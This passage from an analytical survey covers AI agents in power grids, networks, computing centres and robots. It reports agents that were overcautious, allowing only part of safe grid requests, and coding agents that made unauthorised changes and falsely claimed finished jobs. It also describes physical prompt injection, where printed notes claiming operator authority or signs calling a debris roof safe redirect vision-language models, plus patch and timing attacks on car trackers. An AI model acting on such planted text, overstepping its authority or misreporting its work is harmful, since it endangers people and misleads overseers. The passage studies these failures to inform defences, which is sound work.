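A check that simulates every step still depends on the information it has about the grid. Xia tested this on a simulated distribution network with 26 solar installations. When the sun is strong, solar power can push the local voltage above the limit of 5% over the nominal value, so the operator caps how much each installation may export. The agent receives a request to raise some of the caps. A safety gate, software outside the agent, simulates the change and approves it only if the predicted voltages stay within the limit.

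With accurate data, the gate wrongly approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. Xia chose requests close to the limit, so error rates in ordinary operation should be lower. He then introduced one error at a time into the records that both the agent and the gate relied on.

The worst error was a wrong phase label, which led the gate to approve 42% of unsafe requests. Distribution networks usually carry power on three conductors, called phases, and a small solar installation connects to one of them. If the records list the wrong phase, the simulation predicts a voltage rise on a phase with plenty of room for it, while the real rise happens on another. When the records understated the electrical impedance of a side line, the gate approved 24% of unsafe requests. These errors can all occur without an attacker, and Xia notes that distribution records are often wrong.

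The gate approved no unsafe requests when the records contained a larger mistake, a switch in the wrong position. The measurements then differed so much from the expected pattern that a standard statistical test for bad data detected the problem. However, the gate also rejected every safe request until somebody corrected the records. Small errors are more dangerous here because the data still look consistent.

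An attacker can deliberately produce consistent data. With falsified readings from the solar installations, the gate approved 95% of unsafe requests. Adding a stricter margin by lowering the permitted voltage by half a percent only reduced this to 71%, and the gate then rejected half of the safe requests.

Xia's solution was to use readings from a few electricity meters that report through a separate channel. Suppose the false data put the present voltage at 1.034 times nominal, and the simulation predicts that a proposed change will raise it by 0.012. The result is 1.046, below the limit of 1.05, so the ordinary gate approves the change. But an independent meter reads 1.041. Adding the same rise gives 1.053, so the new gate rejects the change. The new gate also applies a quarter or half of a change first and compares the actual rise with the prediction.

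This reduced wrong approvals under attack from 95% to 3%, but the gate rejected 22% of safe requests when the data were sound. The gate worked less well when Xia added the same four meter readings to the data from which the operator's software estimates the state of the grid, because the false readings largely outweighed them. At a similar rate of false rejections, that version approved 32% of unsafe requests, while a gate that compared the meters directly with the limit approved 8%.

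The independent gate also had weaknesses. Attackers who knew its design initially got 87% of unsafe requests through by exploiting how the simulation predicted the voltage rise. After Xia changed that calculation, they got 20% through. When phase labels were wrong, the gate still approved 12% of unsafe requests, partly because the meters' readings were independent but their phase labels came from the same faulty records.

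### What the agents did with doubtful data

Agents without a gate were not fooled by falsified data, although the ordinary gate had been. Xia had expected them to be fooled too, since they used the same estimate and the same simulation. The agents, three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5), could also choose to read the independent meters, and they did so in at least 89% of runs. Given falsified data, they caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests, while a simple script that trusted the data approved all 174. The agents noticed that the meters read higher than the estimate and then reduced, rejected or escalated the request.

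However, the models were not required to check. When the company managing the solar installations claimed in a note that no verification was necessary, Opus approved none of 29 unsafe requests, but Haiku approved two without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, none of them where the simulation predicted the largest rise.

Phase-label errors were harder for the agents too. Without a gate, Haiku caused violations in 4 of 23 unsafe requests, Sonnet in 1 and Opus in none. With a checking procedure in their instructions, Haiku caused violations in 1, Sonnet in 4 and Opus in 2, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Enforcing the independent gate on the agents' original decisions removed seven violations across all conditions and added none.

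The agents were also more cautious than necessary. In safe cases with good data, they allowed only 68% to 76% of the requested increase, while the trusting script combined with the independent gate allowed 96%. In this test, a simple script with an independent gate might have served a grid operator better than the agents.

In a further trial, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool and compared runs where using it was voluntary with runs where it was compulsory. In the voluntary runs, Haiku used the gate 93% of the time and Sonnet always used it. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Haiku caused 10 violations in 164 unsafe cases when the gate was voluntary and 12 when it was compulsory, and Sonnet caused 11 and 14. Nearly all of these were requests that the gate had approved. Compulsory use matters for an agent that never checks. It stopped all 72 violations by a script of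 that kind, but it also stopped everything else the script tried to do.

Testing part of a change first also carries some risk, because the test is an action on the real grid. In the main trial, the agents chose to run such a test in 1,027 runs, and in 7 of them the test pushed the voltage over the limit. The excess was small (at most 0.07%), but it would not show up in a check of the final decision.

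### Correct advice that comes too late

GAIA belongs to an earlier stage of development. For *GAIA*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's LLaMA2 model on 160,000 examples to advise dispatchers, who balance a power grid from minute to minute. It covers adjusting generators, judging whether the grid can withstand the loss of a line, and black start (restoring a grid after a total blackout). GAIA answers without calling a solver, but much of its training data came from simulations.

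Al-Refai and colleagues note that during rare events, GAIA's recommendation may be correct but arrive late or convey too little urgency. A test that scores only the content of the advice would miss this failure. For example, a line might be due to trip after ten minutes of overload. The model recommends the right load reduction after one minute but words it like a routine suggestion, and the dispatcher reads it after twelve minutes, when the line has already tripped.

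GAIA's published scores would do little to expose such a problem. GPT-4, which had also written and reviewed part of the training material, graded the answers for qualities such as factuality and safety. On dispatch tasks, the largest version of GAIA scored 9.75 for safety and 5.86 for factuality. The smallest unmodified LLaMA2 scored almost the same for safety, 9.74, but only 4.58 for factuality. A model that gets the facts wrong so often cannot be a safe adviser in the engineering sense, so the safety score probably reflects careful wording. The general knowledge table also gives two versions of GAIA identical scores in every column, and three of those four scores match the largest version's dispatch scores, which looks like a copying error.

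The training data have a subtler problem. Cheng and colleagues labelled the disconnection of a line as safe if an optimising solver could still find a solution afterwards. The solver can change the generators' output, so a solution means that a safe arrangement exists, but the grid may not reach it in time. If the generators need 15 minutes to get there and a neighbouring line can bear the overload for only 10, a model trained on these labels would still classify the disconnection as safe.

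Researchers have measured the speed of some of the newer systems. Grid-Agent took between 6 and about 16 seconds on average with the larger models, partly because Zhang and colleagues limited how long the Gemini models could reason. GridMind's search for critical lines took 25 seconds with the fastest models and 93 with GPT-5. These times are short enough for problems that develop over minutes, but protective relays must still handle faults that damage equipment within a fraction of a second.

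### Messages that change along the way

Advice can also become inaccurate before anyone reads it. Ghosh and Mittal warn that false information can cascade through electrical-engineering agents as one language model after another rewrites it. They discuss this alongside deliberate misinformation and tampering with tools, but a cascade can also start from a true report. For example, a monitoring agent might write, "Transformer 2 reads 96 °C, but nobody has calibrated the sensor since March." A second agent summarises this as "Transformer 2 is overheating". A third, which plans the next day's operation, lists the transformer as unavailable and moves its load elsewhere. Each version is a reasonable paraphrase of the one before, but the last is wrong because the caveat about the sensor was lost.

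GridMind reduces this risk by having its agents exchange structured records as well as prose. The records have fixed fields for quantities such as cost, voltage and line loading, so a later agent can read the original number. But if the records have a field for temperature and none for the sensor's condition, every record will leave out any doubt about the sensor, as the summary did.

### From an operator's sentence to a network configuration

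Communication networks pose a similar translation problem when an operator gives an order. In intent-based networking, the operator states an aim and software works out the settings. A language model may first translate that aim into an intermediate language that is more precise than English but still readable. The operator confirms this version, and ordinary software compiles it into commands for each device.

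Take the imaginary request "Give the hospital priority over guest Wi-Fi during the day."

| Phrase | Intermediate version | What the devices receive | Where it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the hospital" | Group: hospital | A list of network addresses | Does it include the clinics across town? |
| "priority" | Reserve 600 megabits per second | Queue settings on every router along the path | The operator may have meant first place in the queue, with nothing reserved |
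| "guest Wi-Fi" | Group: guests | The number of a virtual network | A visiting nurse's monitor may be on it |
| "during the day" | 08:00 to 18:00 | A timed rule | The night shift loses its priority |

The intermediate version lets the operator catch a wrong reading of "priority" or "day" before anything changes. It helps less with "the hospital", because the phrase is the same in both versions and the uncertainty is in the list of addresses it refers to. An agent would help more here by asking which buildings are meant than by translating more fluently.

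Confirmation also covers only one request at a time. Suppose the link can carry 1,000 megabits per second and another operator has already reserved 500 for security cameras. Each request is valid alone, but together they need 1,100. The compiler can report this conflict if it compares new requests with existing ones. But a conflict can also arise later. The two services might start on separate links, and after a cable fails at night, the software might reroute them onto the same link with nobody there to confirm the change. A test of such a system therefore has to include sequences of requests and failures, because these conflicts can occur even when every sentence is translated perfectly.

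### Checkpoints, checksums and silent corruption

Computing centres have used rollback for decades, in the form of checkpointing. A long job regularly saves its complete state, and if a machine fails, the job restarts from the last saved copy. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely loses work. A common approximation for the best interval is

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

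If a save takes five minutes and a machine fails once every 24 hours on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1/12 × 24) = 2 hours.

A recovery agent can read the alarms, identify the failed machine, move the job elsewhere and restore the checkpoint. This is a promising task for an agent because every step except diagnosis has a well-tested tool, but diagnosis is difficult. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) introduced AgentChaosBench, which injects faults into five applications built from language-model agents. The faults included slow or failed tools, corrupted tool output and messages sent to the wrong agent. Language models that examined the records of 275 controlled runs were poor at naming the type of fault and finding the affected component. Comparing a faulty run with a fault-free run on the same input helped with some faults, but such a comparison is rarely possible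 in a live service.

The benchmark tests only diagnosis, and the faults it covers are in the agent software, so it does not measure how often repairs fail in a computing centre. It does suggest how a repair could make matters worse. Suppose ten servers each run at 85% of capacity and one of them is faulty. Removing the faulty server raises the load on the other nine to 94%. If the agent first removes a healthy server by mistake and then the faulty one, the remaining eight would need to run at 106%, and the service would start dropping requests.

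All of this assumes that a fault leaves some trace, but in silent data corruption a processor or memory chip produces a wrong value without reporting an error. Computing centres protect stored data with checksums, short numbers that a program calculates from a file. If the file changes later, the checksum no longer matches. But if a processor miscalculates a value before the job saves it, the program calculates the checksum from a file that already contains the error, so the check doesn't detect it.

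Suppose a job saves a checkpoint every two hours, a processor corrupts a value at 03:00, and someone notices implausible results at 11:00. The checkpoints from 04:00, 06:00, 08:00 and 10:00 all contain the error but pass their checksums. If an agent restores the latest one, the job will run without alarms and the agent will report a successful recovery. The last sound checkpoint, from 02:00, will already have been deleted if the centre keeps only the four most recent.

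Running the calculation again can reveal the error, provided it runs on different hardware, since the same faulty processor may make the same mistake twice. That doubles the cost. For some calculations there is a cheaper test. When a program multiplies two tables of numbers, the column totals of the result must equal the column totals of the first table multiplied by the second. For example:

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50)

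The columns of the result add up to 62 and 72. The columns of the first table add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying these by the second table gives the same totals, 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. If a faulty processor returns 51 instead of 50, the second column adds up to 73, which no longer matches. A recovery agent with access to such a test could work backwards through the checkpoints until it found one from before the error. The test does not catch mistakes in the input, because the totals will still match if the 8 was already wrong when it arrived.

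## Controlled tests in vehicles, robots and drones

A robot cannot undo a collision the way a computing centre can restart a spoiled job from a checkpoint. For example, a delivery robot might enter a hospital corridor that ends in a closed glass door. The camera sees through the glass, so the perception software, which turns images into a list of objects and distances, reports no objects for the next 12 metres. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) interprets the scene as an open corridor and plans a route to the ward at the far end. The controller converts the plan into wheel speeds, and the motors, which are the actuators here, follow them precisely. The robot drives into the door because the perception software missed it, even though every later stage worked correctly with the information it received.

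These stages run at very different speeds. A motor controller typically corrects its output hundreds of times a second, while a language model may need seconds for one decision. *α³-Bench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026) timed sixteen models as they produced complete drone missions, written as dialogues of 8 to 12 turns. The average time per mission ranged from 11 seconds for ChatGPT-4o to 314 for Kimi K2 Thinking, or roughly 1 to 30 seconds per turn. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel roughly 10 to 300 metres during one turn. The model can therefore choose the destination, but a faster system has to avoid obstacles. Human approval is also too slow for this, since an operator who needs five seconds to read a request cannot help with an obstacle two seconds away.

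### Signs that a robot obeys

A robot's camera picks up any writing in front of it, so an attacker can attempt prompt injection with a sheet of paper. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three vision-language models, without moving a robot arm. The models were given photographs of a table with three baskets, taken from above the arm, and asked where to put a piece of fruit. The right answer was always the blue basket. Each photograph included a printed note, either one of 20 attempts to redirect the robot or a harmless "Have a nice day!" The models gave 5,670 answers in all, across three table layouts, three wordings of the operator's command and ten repeats of each combination.

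The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never changed the outcome. The researchers tested each model on 180 combinations of note, layout and command, repeating each one ten times. They used the setting that makes a model's answers vary least, so the repeats mostly show whether an answer is stable and add little to the sample size.

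Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Those that claimed the authority of an operator, a system update or a safety rule succeeded between 57% and 80% of the time with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. One order, supposedly from an operator, averaged 80% across the three models. Qwen must have followed it in at least about 40% of trials, even if GPT-4o and Gemini always did, so Qwen was more vulnerable to this order than its low overall rate suggests.

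The notes misled Gemini more often when the operator gave more detailed instructions. The rate was 21% when the operator named only the destination and 41% when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that this is because a note can rewrite the rule when the operator has stated it.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the model had read it and put it ahead of the operator's command. Inattention is probably only part of the reason Qwen resisted the attacks. The researchers attribute its resistance to inattention because its explanations usually didn't mention the notes, but their counts imply that when Qwen did mention a note, it rejected the note about four times in five, compared with two in five for Gemini and fewer than one in four for GPT-4o.

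Simple defences worked well. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attack success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o, 0.3% for Gemini and zero for Qwen. Asking the same model to check the plan in a separate call cut the rate to 4.1%, 2.9% and zero, respectively. Blanking out all text in the photograph stopped every attack, but it also prevents the robot from reading medicine labels and warnings.

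*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows how hard it is for an agent to decide which text in its surroundings to act on. It describes two demonstrations on a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4o. In one, a handwritten note warned that the paint on a toy rabbit was still wet, and the agent moved the toy anyway. In the other, the words "stop look around" in a nearby artwork made it refuse a legitimate request. Ignoring all text would prevent the second mistake, but the agent would then always miss warnings like the one about wet paint. The researchers' own method judges whether a piece of text is relevant to the task. It handled both cases correctly, though two cases are too few to show how often it would fail. Text can also be relevant but come from someone with no authority to instruct the robot. One of the notes on the sorting table claimed that the blue basket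 was out of service. A conscientious worker would obey that note if a colleague had written it, but a photograph cannot show who wrote it.

### Signs as false evidence

A sign can also mislead an agent with a false claim rather than an order. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) simulated a drone that had to choose between landing on a clear rooftop and one strewn with debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed among the debris in 92% of runs when a sign declared that roof safe. A rule to ignore instructions in the scene might not prevent this, because the sign gives false information about the roof, as a faulty sensor would.

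The same researchers tested a small robotic car that took its driving commands from GPT-4o. The model received photographs from the car's camera. Another vehicle blocked the car's path, so the right command was to stop. GPT-4o commanded the car to proceed 4.3% of the time without a sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the blocking vehicle, and 92.5% with one off to the side. In one explanation, GPT-4o identified a collision risk if the car moved forward, but then interpreted the sign as meaning that moving was safe.

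Burbano and colleagues used a program to search for effective wording and colours for these signs. On still images of rooftops, the finished signs misled GPT-4o 73% of the time, compared with 26% for plain black-and-white versions, so an attacker who skipped this search would probably succeed less often. But the attacker doesn't need access to the robot. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 70% to 98% in two simulators, using text chosen without querying the target system.

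GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist injected text much better in digital tasks. These rates are therefore unlikely to predict how current models would perform, although resisting malicious instructions in an email is only weak evidence that a model would resist them on a sign.

### A false picture of the road

An agent that plans with a language model may still get its list of nearby objects from conventional perception software. In a self-driving car, this software consists mainly of a detector, which finds objects in each camera frame, and a tracker, which follows them from frame to frame and estimates their speed. The tracker accepts an object only after it has appeared in several consecutive frames and keeps it for a while after it disappears, so brief detector mistakes usually do no harm.

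The tracker's memory can also preserve a mistake. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *ControlLoc* that an attack lasting about three frames on average could make a tracker lose a vehicle's true position, and that the effect can last for dozens of frames. At 30 frames a second, for example, an error lasting 45 frames would persist for 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels about 17 metres.

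They tested the attack physically by placing a printed patch on the back of an ordinary car, filming it inside and on top of a parking structure, and running the videos through the perception software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. The attack succeeded in 31 of 40 videos, and the software worked normally in every scenario without the patch. They then fed the false positions into a simulated car running Apollo. The simulated car hit the vehicle ahead in 57 of 80 runs where the attack made that vehicle appear to be out of its path, and stopped needlessly in 73 of 80 runs where the attack made a vehicle appear to be in its path. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector, so this attack is harder to carry out than printing a sign.

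Perception can also be accurate but too late. In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a projector to make the detector register large numbers of phantom objects. The tracker has to compare each detection with the objects it already follows, so its work can grow with the square of the number of tracked objects. In videos from real parking lots, processing a frame took 2.5 seconds on average, compared with about 0.04 seconds for ordinary driving footage.

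In simulation, delayed cars collided or ran a stop sign in 58 of 60 runs. The researchers chose the least affected tracker for these runs, so the delay was shorter than the full 2.5 seconds. They measured its average at a little under one second, in which time a car at 35 miles per hour travels about 15 metres.

Attacks that work digitally can carry over poorly to the physical world. *SlowTrack* (2023) reports a 95% crash rate for an earlier timing attack but warns that the attack might not work outside the computer. When the SlowPerception team adapted it for a projector, it delayed perception by only about 0.3 seconds and caused a violation in 2 of 60 simulated runs. The team was promoting a rival method, but its results support the original warning.

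The table shows how much of each test took place in the physical world.

| Test | Physical part | Simulated or omitted part | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samarakoon and colleagues, sorting table | Table, baskets and printed notes | Movement of the arm | 1,800 per model | 5.0% to 29.4% |
| Burbano and colleagues, small car | Car, camera and printed signs | Success judged from commands | Photographs in varied light and positions | 87.8% and 92.5% with GPT-4o |
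| Burbano and colleagues, drone | None | City, flight and landing | Repeated simulated flights | 92% |
| Ma and colleagues, ControlLoc videos | Car, patch and camera | Driving decisions | 40 videos | 77.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, ControlLoc driving | False positions modelled on the videos | Car, road and collision | 160 runs | 81.3% |
| Ma and colleagues, SlowPerception driving | Delay measured in parking lots | Car, road and collision | 60 runs | 97% |

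The physical evidence is strongest for the early stages, from the camera to the command. All the collisions happened in simulation, where the outcome also depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces brakes and other traffic.

### Unsafe plans without an attacker

Agents also make unsafe plans when nobody is interfering. Ferrag and colleagues gave each of their drone missions a safety score:

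score = 1 − 0.25A − 0.5Z − 0.5D − 0.25B

where A, Z, D and B each equal 1 if the drone broke the rule on altitude, no-fly zones, distance from other drones or battery charge, and 0 if it did not. The score cannot fall below zero. Averages ranged from 0.88 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a perfect 1.00 for Qwen3-Max.

Haiku's average of 0.88 over 50 missions means it lost 6 points in total. (The paper mentions both 50 missions per model and 50 per scenario, but the published averages fit 50 per model.) That would mean 24 unsafe missions if each broke only an altitude or battery rule, or 6 if each lost the full point. Because Haiku received a perfect score for completing its missions, at least 6 missions counted as successes despite breaking a safety rule. Qwen3-Max did better, with no violations in 50 missions, though that result is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 6%.

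The safety averages also leave out missions with invalid output. Gemini 3 Pro's component scores would give it about 0.95 overall, but its published overall score is 0.174. The difference must come from deductions for invalid output and repeated attempts. On a real drone, an unreadable command is also a safety problem, because the drone keeps flying while the software tries again.

Each model wrote out its missions as text, including the operator's lines, with synthetic sensor readings and no actual drone flights. All sixteen models received a perfect score for matching tool calls to their results, so that part of the test did not distinguish between them. The benchmark measures whether a model can write a plan that respects stated rules, which is necessary for safe flight but far from sufficient.

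The attack studies also report failures that occurred without an attack. InternVL, an open model that Burbano and colleagues tested alongside GPT-4o, chose the dangerous rooftop in 22% of one set of images that contained no sign. It also told the small car to drive towards the obstacle 17% of the time without a sign. For an operator who faces no attackers, these figures matter more than the attack rates. The agent that ignored the wet-paint warning also failed without an attack.

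Al-Refai and colleagues find that most evaluations of such machines measure either task completion or resistance to one particular attack. They want benchmarks for driving, aerial tasks and handling objects to report how often an agent acts unsafely, how severe its violations are and how often people have to override it.

### A filter between the planner and the motors

An engineer can use an unverified planner more safely by placing a verified component between it and the motors. This approach is called runtime assurance. The component monitors the planner's commands and overrides the planner when it nears a safety limit.

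One version uses a control barrier function. This is a formula h(x) that takes the state x of the machine, such as its position and speed, and returns a number. The engineer chooses the formula so that the number is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so the machine cannot cross the limit. Even if the machine always moves as fast as the filter permits, h shrinks as h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is its starting value, and never reaches zero.

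If h is the distance to a wall in metres and α is 1 per second, a robot 2 metres away may approach at no more than 2 metres per second. If the planner commands 3 metres per second, the filter cuts the speed to 2. The limit falls as the robot approaches, reaching 1 metre per second at 1 metre from the wall. A robot that starts 2 metres away and always moves at the maximum permitted speed is still 27 centimetres from the wall after two seconds.

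The Simplex arrangement replaces the planner's controller instead of modifying its commands. An advanced controller, which may be an agent, normally runs the machine, with a simpler verified controller in reserve. A switch transfers control to the reserve controller while that controller can still bring the machine to safety. If a robot moves at 3 metres per second and the reserve controller can brake at 3 metres per second squared, the robot needs 3²/(2 × 3) = 1.5 metres to stop. If the switch checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.3 metres between checks, so the switch must be set to act at least 1.8 metres from an obstacle.

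Al-Refai and colleagues describe a version called Black-Box Simplex, which doesn't need full access to the advanced controller's internal model. That suits language models, whose internal workings engineers cannot verify. The reserve controller still needs a safe action to take. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but a drone with an empty battery cannot hover, and a car that stops in fast traffic may cause a collision.

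### What the filter can see

These filters are useful because they work whatever caused the bad command. The speed limit near a wall stays the same whether the planner misidentified something in the room, followed a forged notice or made an arithmetic error. In the test with the small car, a filter with its own distance sensor would probably have prevented the collision, because a printed sign does not change the measured distance to the obstacle. A filter is also much smaller than a language model and easier to verify.

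But the guarantee covers only what the filter models and senses. If the sensor reads 4 metres when the wall is 2 metres away, the filter permits 4 metres per second and leaves the planned speed of 3 metres per second unchanged. If the sensor always reports twice the true distance, the robot still stays clear of the wall, because the permitted speed falls towards zero as it approaches. But a sensor that always reads 2 metres too far leaves the permitted speed at 2 metres per second at the moment of impact. A delayed reading also overstates the distance, by 3 metres if the robot is approaching at 3 metres per second and the reading is one second old.

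Engineers can subtract a margin for errors they expect. If the sensor may overstate the distance by half a metre, they can set h to the reading minus 0.5, so that a reading of 2 metres permits only 1.5 metres per second. The robot then moves more slowly even when the sensor is accurate, and a larger error than expected can still cause a collision.

The wall example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. On a wet floor where it can brake at only 0.8 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 2.5 metres to stop. If it is 2 metres from the wall, it hits the wall even though the filter approved its speed. A better formula would subtract the braking distance, but the engineer would need to know how slippery the floor was.

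A filter that relies on the main perception software shares its mistakes. In the ControlLoc simulations, it would have let the car drive into a vehicle that the tracker had wrongly placed outside the car's path. When the tracker wrongly placed a vehicle in the car's path, a working filter would have braked unnecessarily. Separate radar could help in both cases, just as independent meters improved the safety gate in the power-grid tests. The filter could also check the age of its data. If the newest picture of the road is more than 0.2 seconds old, the car can slow down whatever the cause of the delay, although an attacker could exploit that rule to stop the car.

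A robot can cause harm without exceeding its physical limits. An arm can put fruit in the wrong basket while staying well within its safe range, and a hospital robot could deliver the wrong medicine without coming near a wall. Filters that enforce physical limits can prevent many collisions, but they can't stop a robot from performing the wrong task within those limits. On balance, they are still worth having on any machine that a language model can set in motion, provided the filters have their own sensors.

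### Trigger rates and combined attacks

The remaining risk depends partly on how often the planner proposes something unsafe. Suppose a filter misses one unsafe command in a thousand. If the planner produces one unsafe command an hour, about 10⁻³ per hour get through, which is a hundred times the upper bound for SIL 1. If it produces one every thousand hours, the rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is within the SIL 1 range. Testing the filter alone cannot distinguish these cases, because the filter is the same in both.

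Al-Refai and colleagues find that studies rarely report this number. They also find little evidence on how filters perform outside the conditions they were designed for, or on whether a safe fallback exists when both the planner and the filter are uncertain. Recording every intervention would take little effort, and a sudden rise could warn the operator, before the filter missed anything, that the agent had left its operational design domain.

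The same survey finds that researchers usually test attacks on one layer at a time. Some attacks deceive the camera, others falsify satellite positioning or interfere with messages between vehicles, and others use signs that the language model reads. A defence that works against one of these attacks may fail when an attacker combines them. For example, an attacker might use a sign to instruct the agent to drive on and a patch to hide the obstacle from the filter.

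Multiplying success rates from separate tests does not give the risk of a combined attack, partly because the tests used different machines and partly because the effects can reinforce each other. A one-second delay shortens a robot's warning distance by 2 metres at 2 metres per second and by 4 metres at 4 metres per second. A sign that causes the agent to double its speed would therefore double the distance lost to the delay and quadruple the braking distance.

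## Fault reports and records of agents in use

Developers who build products on agent software run into faults in it and report many of them on GitHub, a website where open-source projects keep their code. A GitHub issue usually describes a problem, and a pull request proposes a change to the code, often a repair. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) used these records in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* to work out where agent software breaks and why.

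The researchers searched for projects about AI agents that were active in June 2025 and kept those written in Python with more than 1,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity) and at least 30 issues. After a manual check, 40 projects remained. Keyword searches and exclusion rules produced 19,947 closed issues and merged pull requests, but about a third of a hand-checked sample were unrelated to faults. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 sort the whole set, which left 13,602. In a trial on 68 items, GPT-4.1 had found 97% of the real faults but classified only 83% of the items correctly, so the final set probably includes some items unrelated to faults.

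Shah and colleagues read a random sample of 385 of the 13,602 items and derived from it 34 types of fault in four groups. The largest group, with 155 faults, concerns infrastructure, such as packages that will not install and errors that the software hides. Another 86 faults concern reasoning and control, 67 concern context and memory, and 62 concern tools and outside services. These add up to 370, and the counts of symptoms and causes also fall short of 385, so some faults presumably lack a label. Of the 86 reasoning and control faults, 48 lie in the connection to the model rather than in its judgement, for example a wrong model name or a miscounted length of text.

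### Two faults from cause to symptom

The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was a data schema mismatch, in which one component passes data in a form that the next is not designed to accept. Dependency drift was second, at 21.9%, and occurs when an outside package changes or stops supporting some kind of computer, and the software that relies on it has not been updated to match.

MindsDB, a project that connects AI models to databases, had a fault in which the software incorrectly converted missing values in a table. A later step received markers meaning "not a number", and the processing failed. A meter that drops out for a minute could cause the same fault in a control room. The MindsDB failure was visible, but a similar fault could go unnoticed. In most programming languages, testing whether "not a number" is above or below a limit gives false. A safety check that blocks a command if the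 load is above 100 MW would therefore let the command through, while a check that allows the command only if the load is at most 100 MW would stop it.

Shah and colleagues illustrate dependency drift with CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents. CrewAI required a package that does not run on Windows, so Windows users could not install it. That is a nuisance, but drift can also break an agent that already works. For instance, after an update, OpenAI's client software stopped accepting a time-limit setting that Microsoft's AutoGen framework was sending, and the agents' requests to the model failed. A plant that depended on such an agent would lose it on the day of the update.

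Less common faults in the sample look more dangerous for a plant. Langflow, a tool for assembling agents, ran the same workflow several times because of a wrong setting. This duplicated its tool calls, which would be serious if one of them toggled a breaker. CAMEL, another framework, stored wrong times in an agent's memory, so an old reading could look like a new one. MindsDB failed to report errors when it deleted data.

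### From symptom back to cause

The researchers also searched for labels that occur together. The table lists their five strongest links from a symptom to a root cause. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how common each cause is among all faults with a labelled cause.

| Symptom | Root cause | Cases | Share of the symptom | Share of all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation error | Dependency drift | 26 of 28 | 93% | 22% |
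| Build error | Dependency drift | 18 of 32 | 56% | 22% |
| Odd behaviour by the agent | Complicated stored state | 12 of 24 | 50% | 14% |
| Failed exchange with the model | Unstable model interface | 10 of 22 | 45% | 12% |
| Unhandled exception (a crash that no code catches) | Errors not passed on properly | 19 of 45 | 42% | 8% |

Each of the five causes is at least twice as likely once the symptom is known, and some are several times as likely, so a technician could use the list to decide where to look first. But the same researchers labelled both the symptoms and the causes, and some of the links are close to true by definition, such as the one between installation errors and incompatible packages. The link for odd behaviour is more informative: when an agent repeats steps or loses track of its task, the cause is often in the software that stores its state. There were only 24 such cases,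 so the true share caused by that software could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

Shah and colleagues then asked 145 practitioners to rate how relevant each of the 34 fault types was in practice. The average rating was 3.97 out of 5, and at least half of the respondents gave a 4 or 5 to every type except faults in the display of user interfaces. The ratings do not measure frequency. Faults in tools and outside services, the smallest group in the sample, received the highest average (4.04), and infrastructure faults, by far the largest group, received the lowest (3.93), although the gap is small. The researchers invited the leading contributors to the 40 projects, so many respondents may have worked on those projects.

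The written comments are at least as useful as the ratings. One respondent wrote that many failures are outputs that look correct but are logically wrong, and that the list should treat these separately. Another had seen workflows stall because the software never moved on from a request for human approval. Others described agents that kept calling outside services after finishing their task.

### What bug reports leave out

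The 40 projects are popular, maintained and written in Python, which is not the usual language for industrial controllers. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks and only 37 from finished applications, so the study is much better evidence about the parts people use to build agents than about agents at work. A fault type that never occurred among those 37 could still account for up to about 8% of faults in applications.

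The sample also favours faults that a developer can reproduce. Shah and colleagues wanted evidence that somebody had resolved each fault, and they treated reports that nobody could reproduce as noise. That is sensible in a study of software defects, but a language model may make a poor decision once and a good one the next time it is given the same task. The person affected may never report the poor decision, and a developer who repeats the task and gets a good answer sees no fault to repair.

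In a hypothetical set of 1,000 agent failures, 200 are crashes and 800 are bad decisions. If developers report and fix half of the crashes but only 5% of the bad decisions, the records will contain 100 crashes and 40 bad decisions. Crashes then make up 71% of the records but 20% of the failures. Records can also understate how often failures occur within a category, because a defect that thousands of users hit may appear as a single issue.

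Bug reports can still reveal bad decisions if researchers look for them. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) searched 16,586 GitHub issues about coding agents for harm done during ordinary work and confirmed 547 cases. These often involved unauthorised changes, false claims that a job was finished, or failure to stop safely. The researchers rated nearly 60% of the cases as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. People evidently report bad judgement when it harms them, so severe cases are probably overrepresented. More than 65% of the cases arose during bug fixing or system configuration, but these are also common uses of coding agents, so the figure does not show that these tasks are especially risky.

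*Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models and traced them mainly to configuration, deployment and the computing environment rather than flaws in the models. This supports the emphasis on infrastructure, but less strongly than it seems to, because user reports of this kind are also biased towards visible failures.

### What execution traces show

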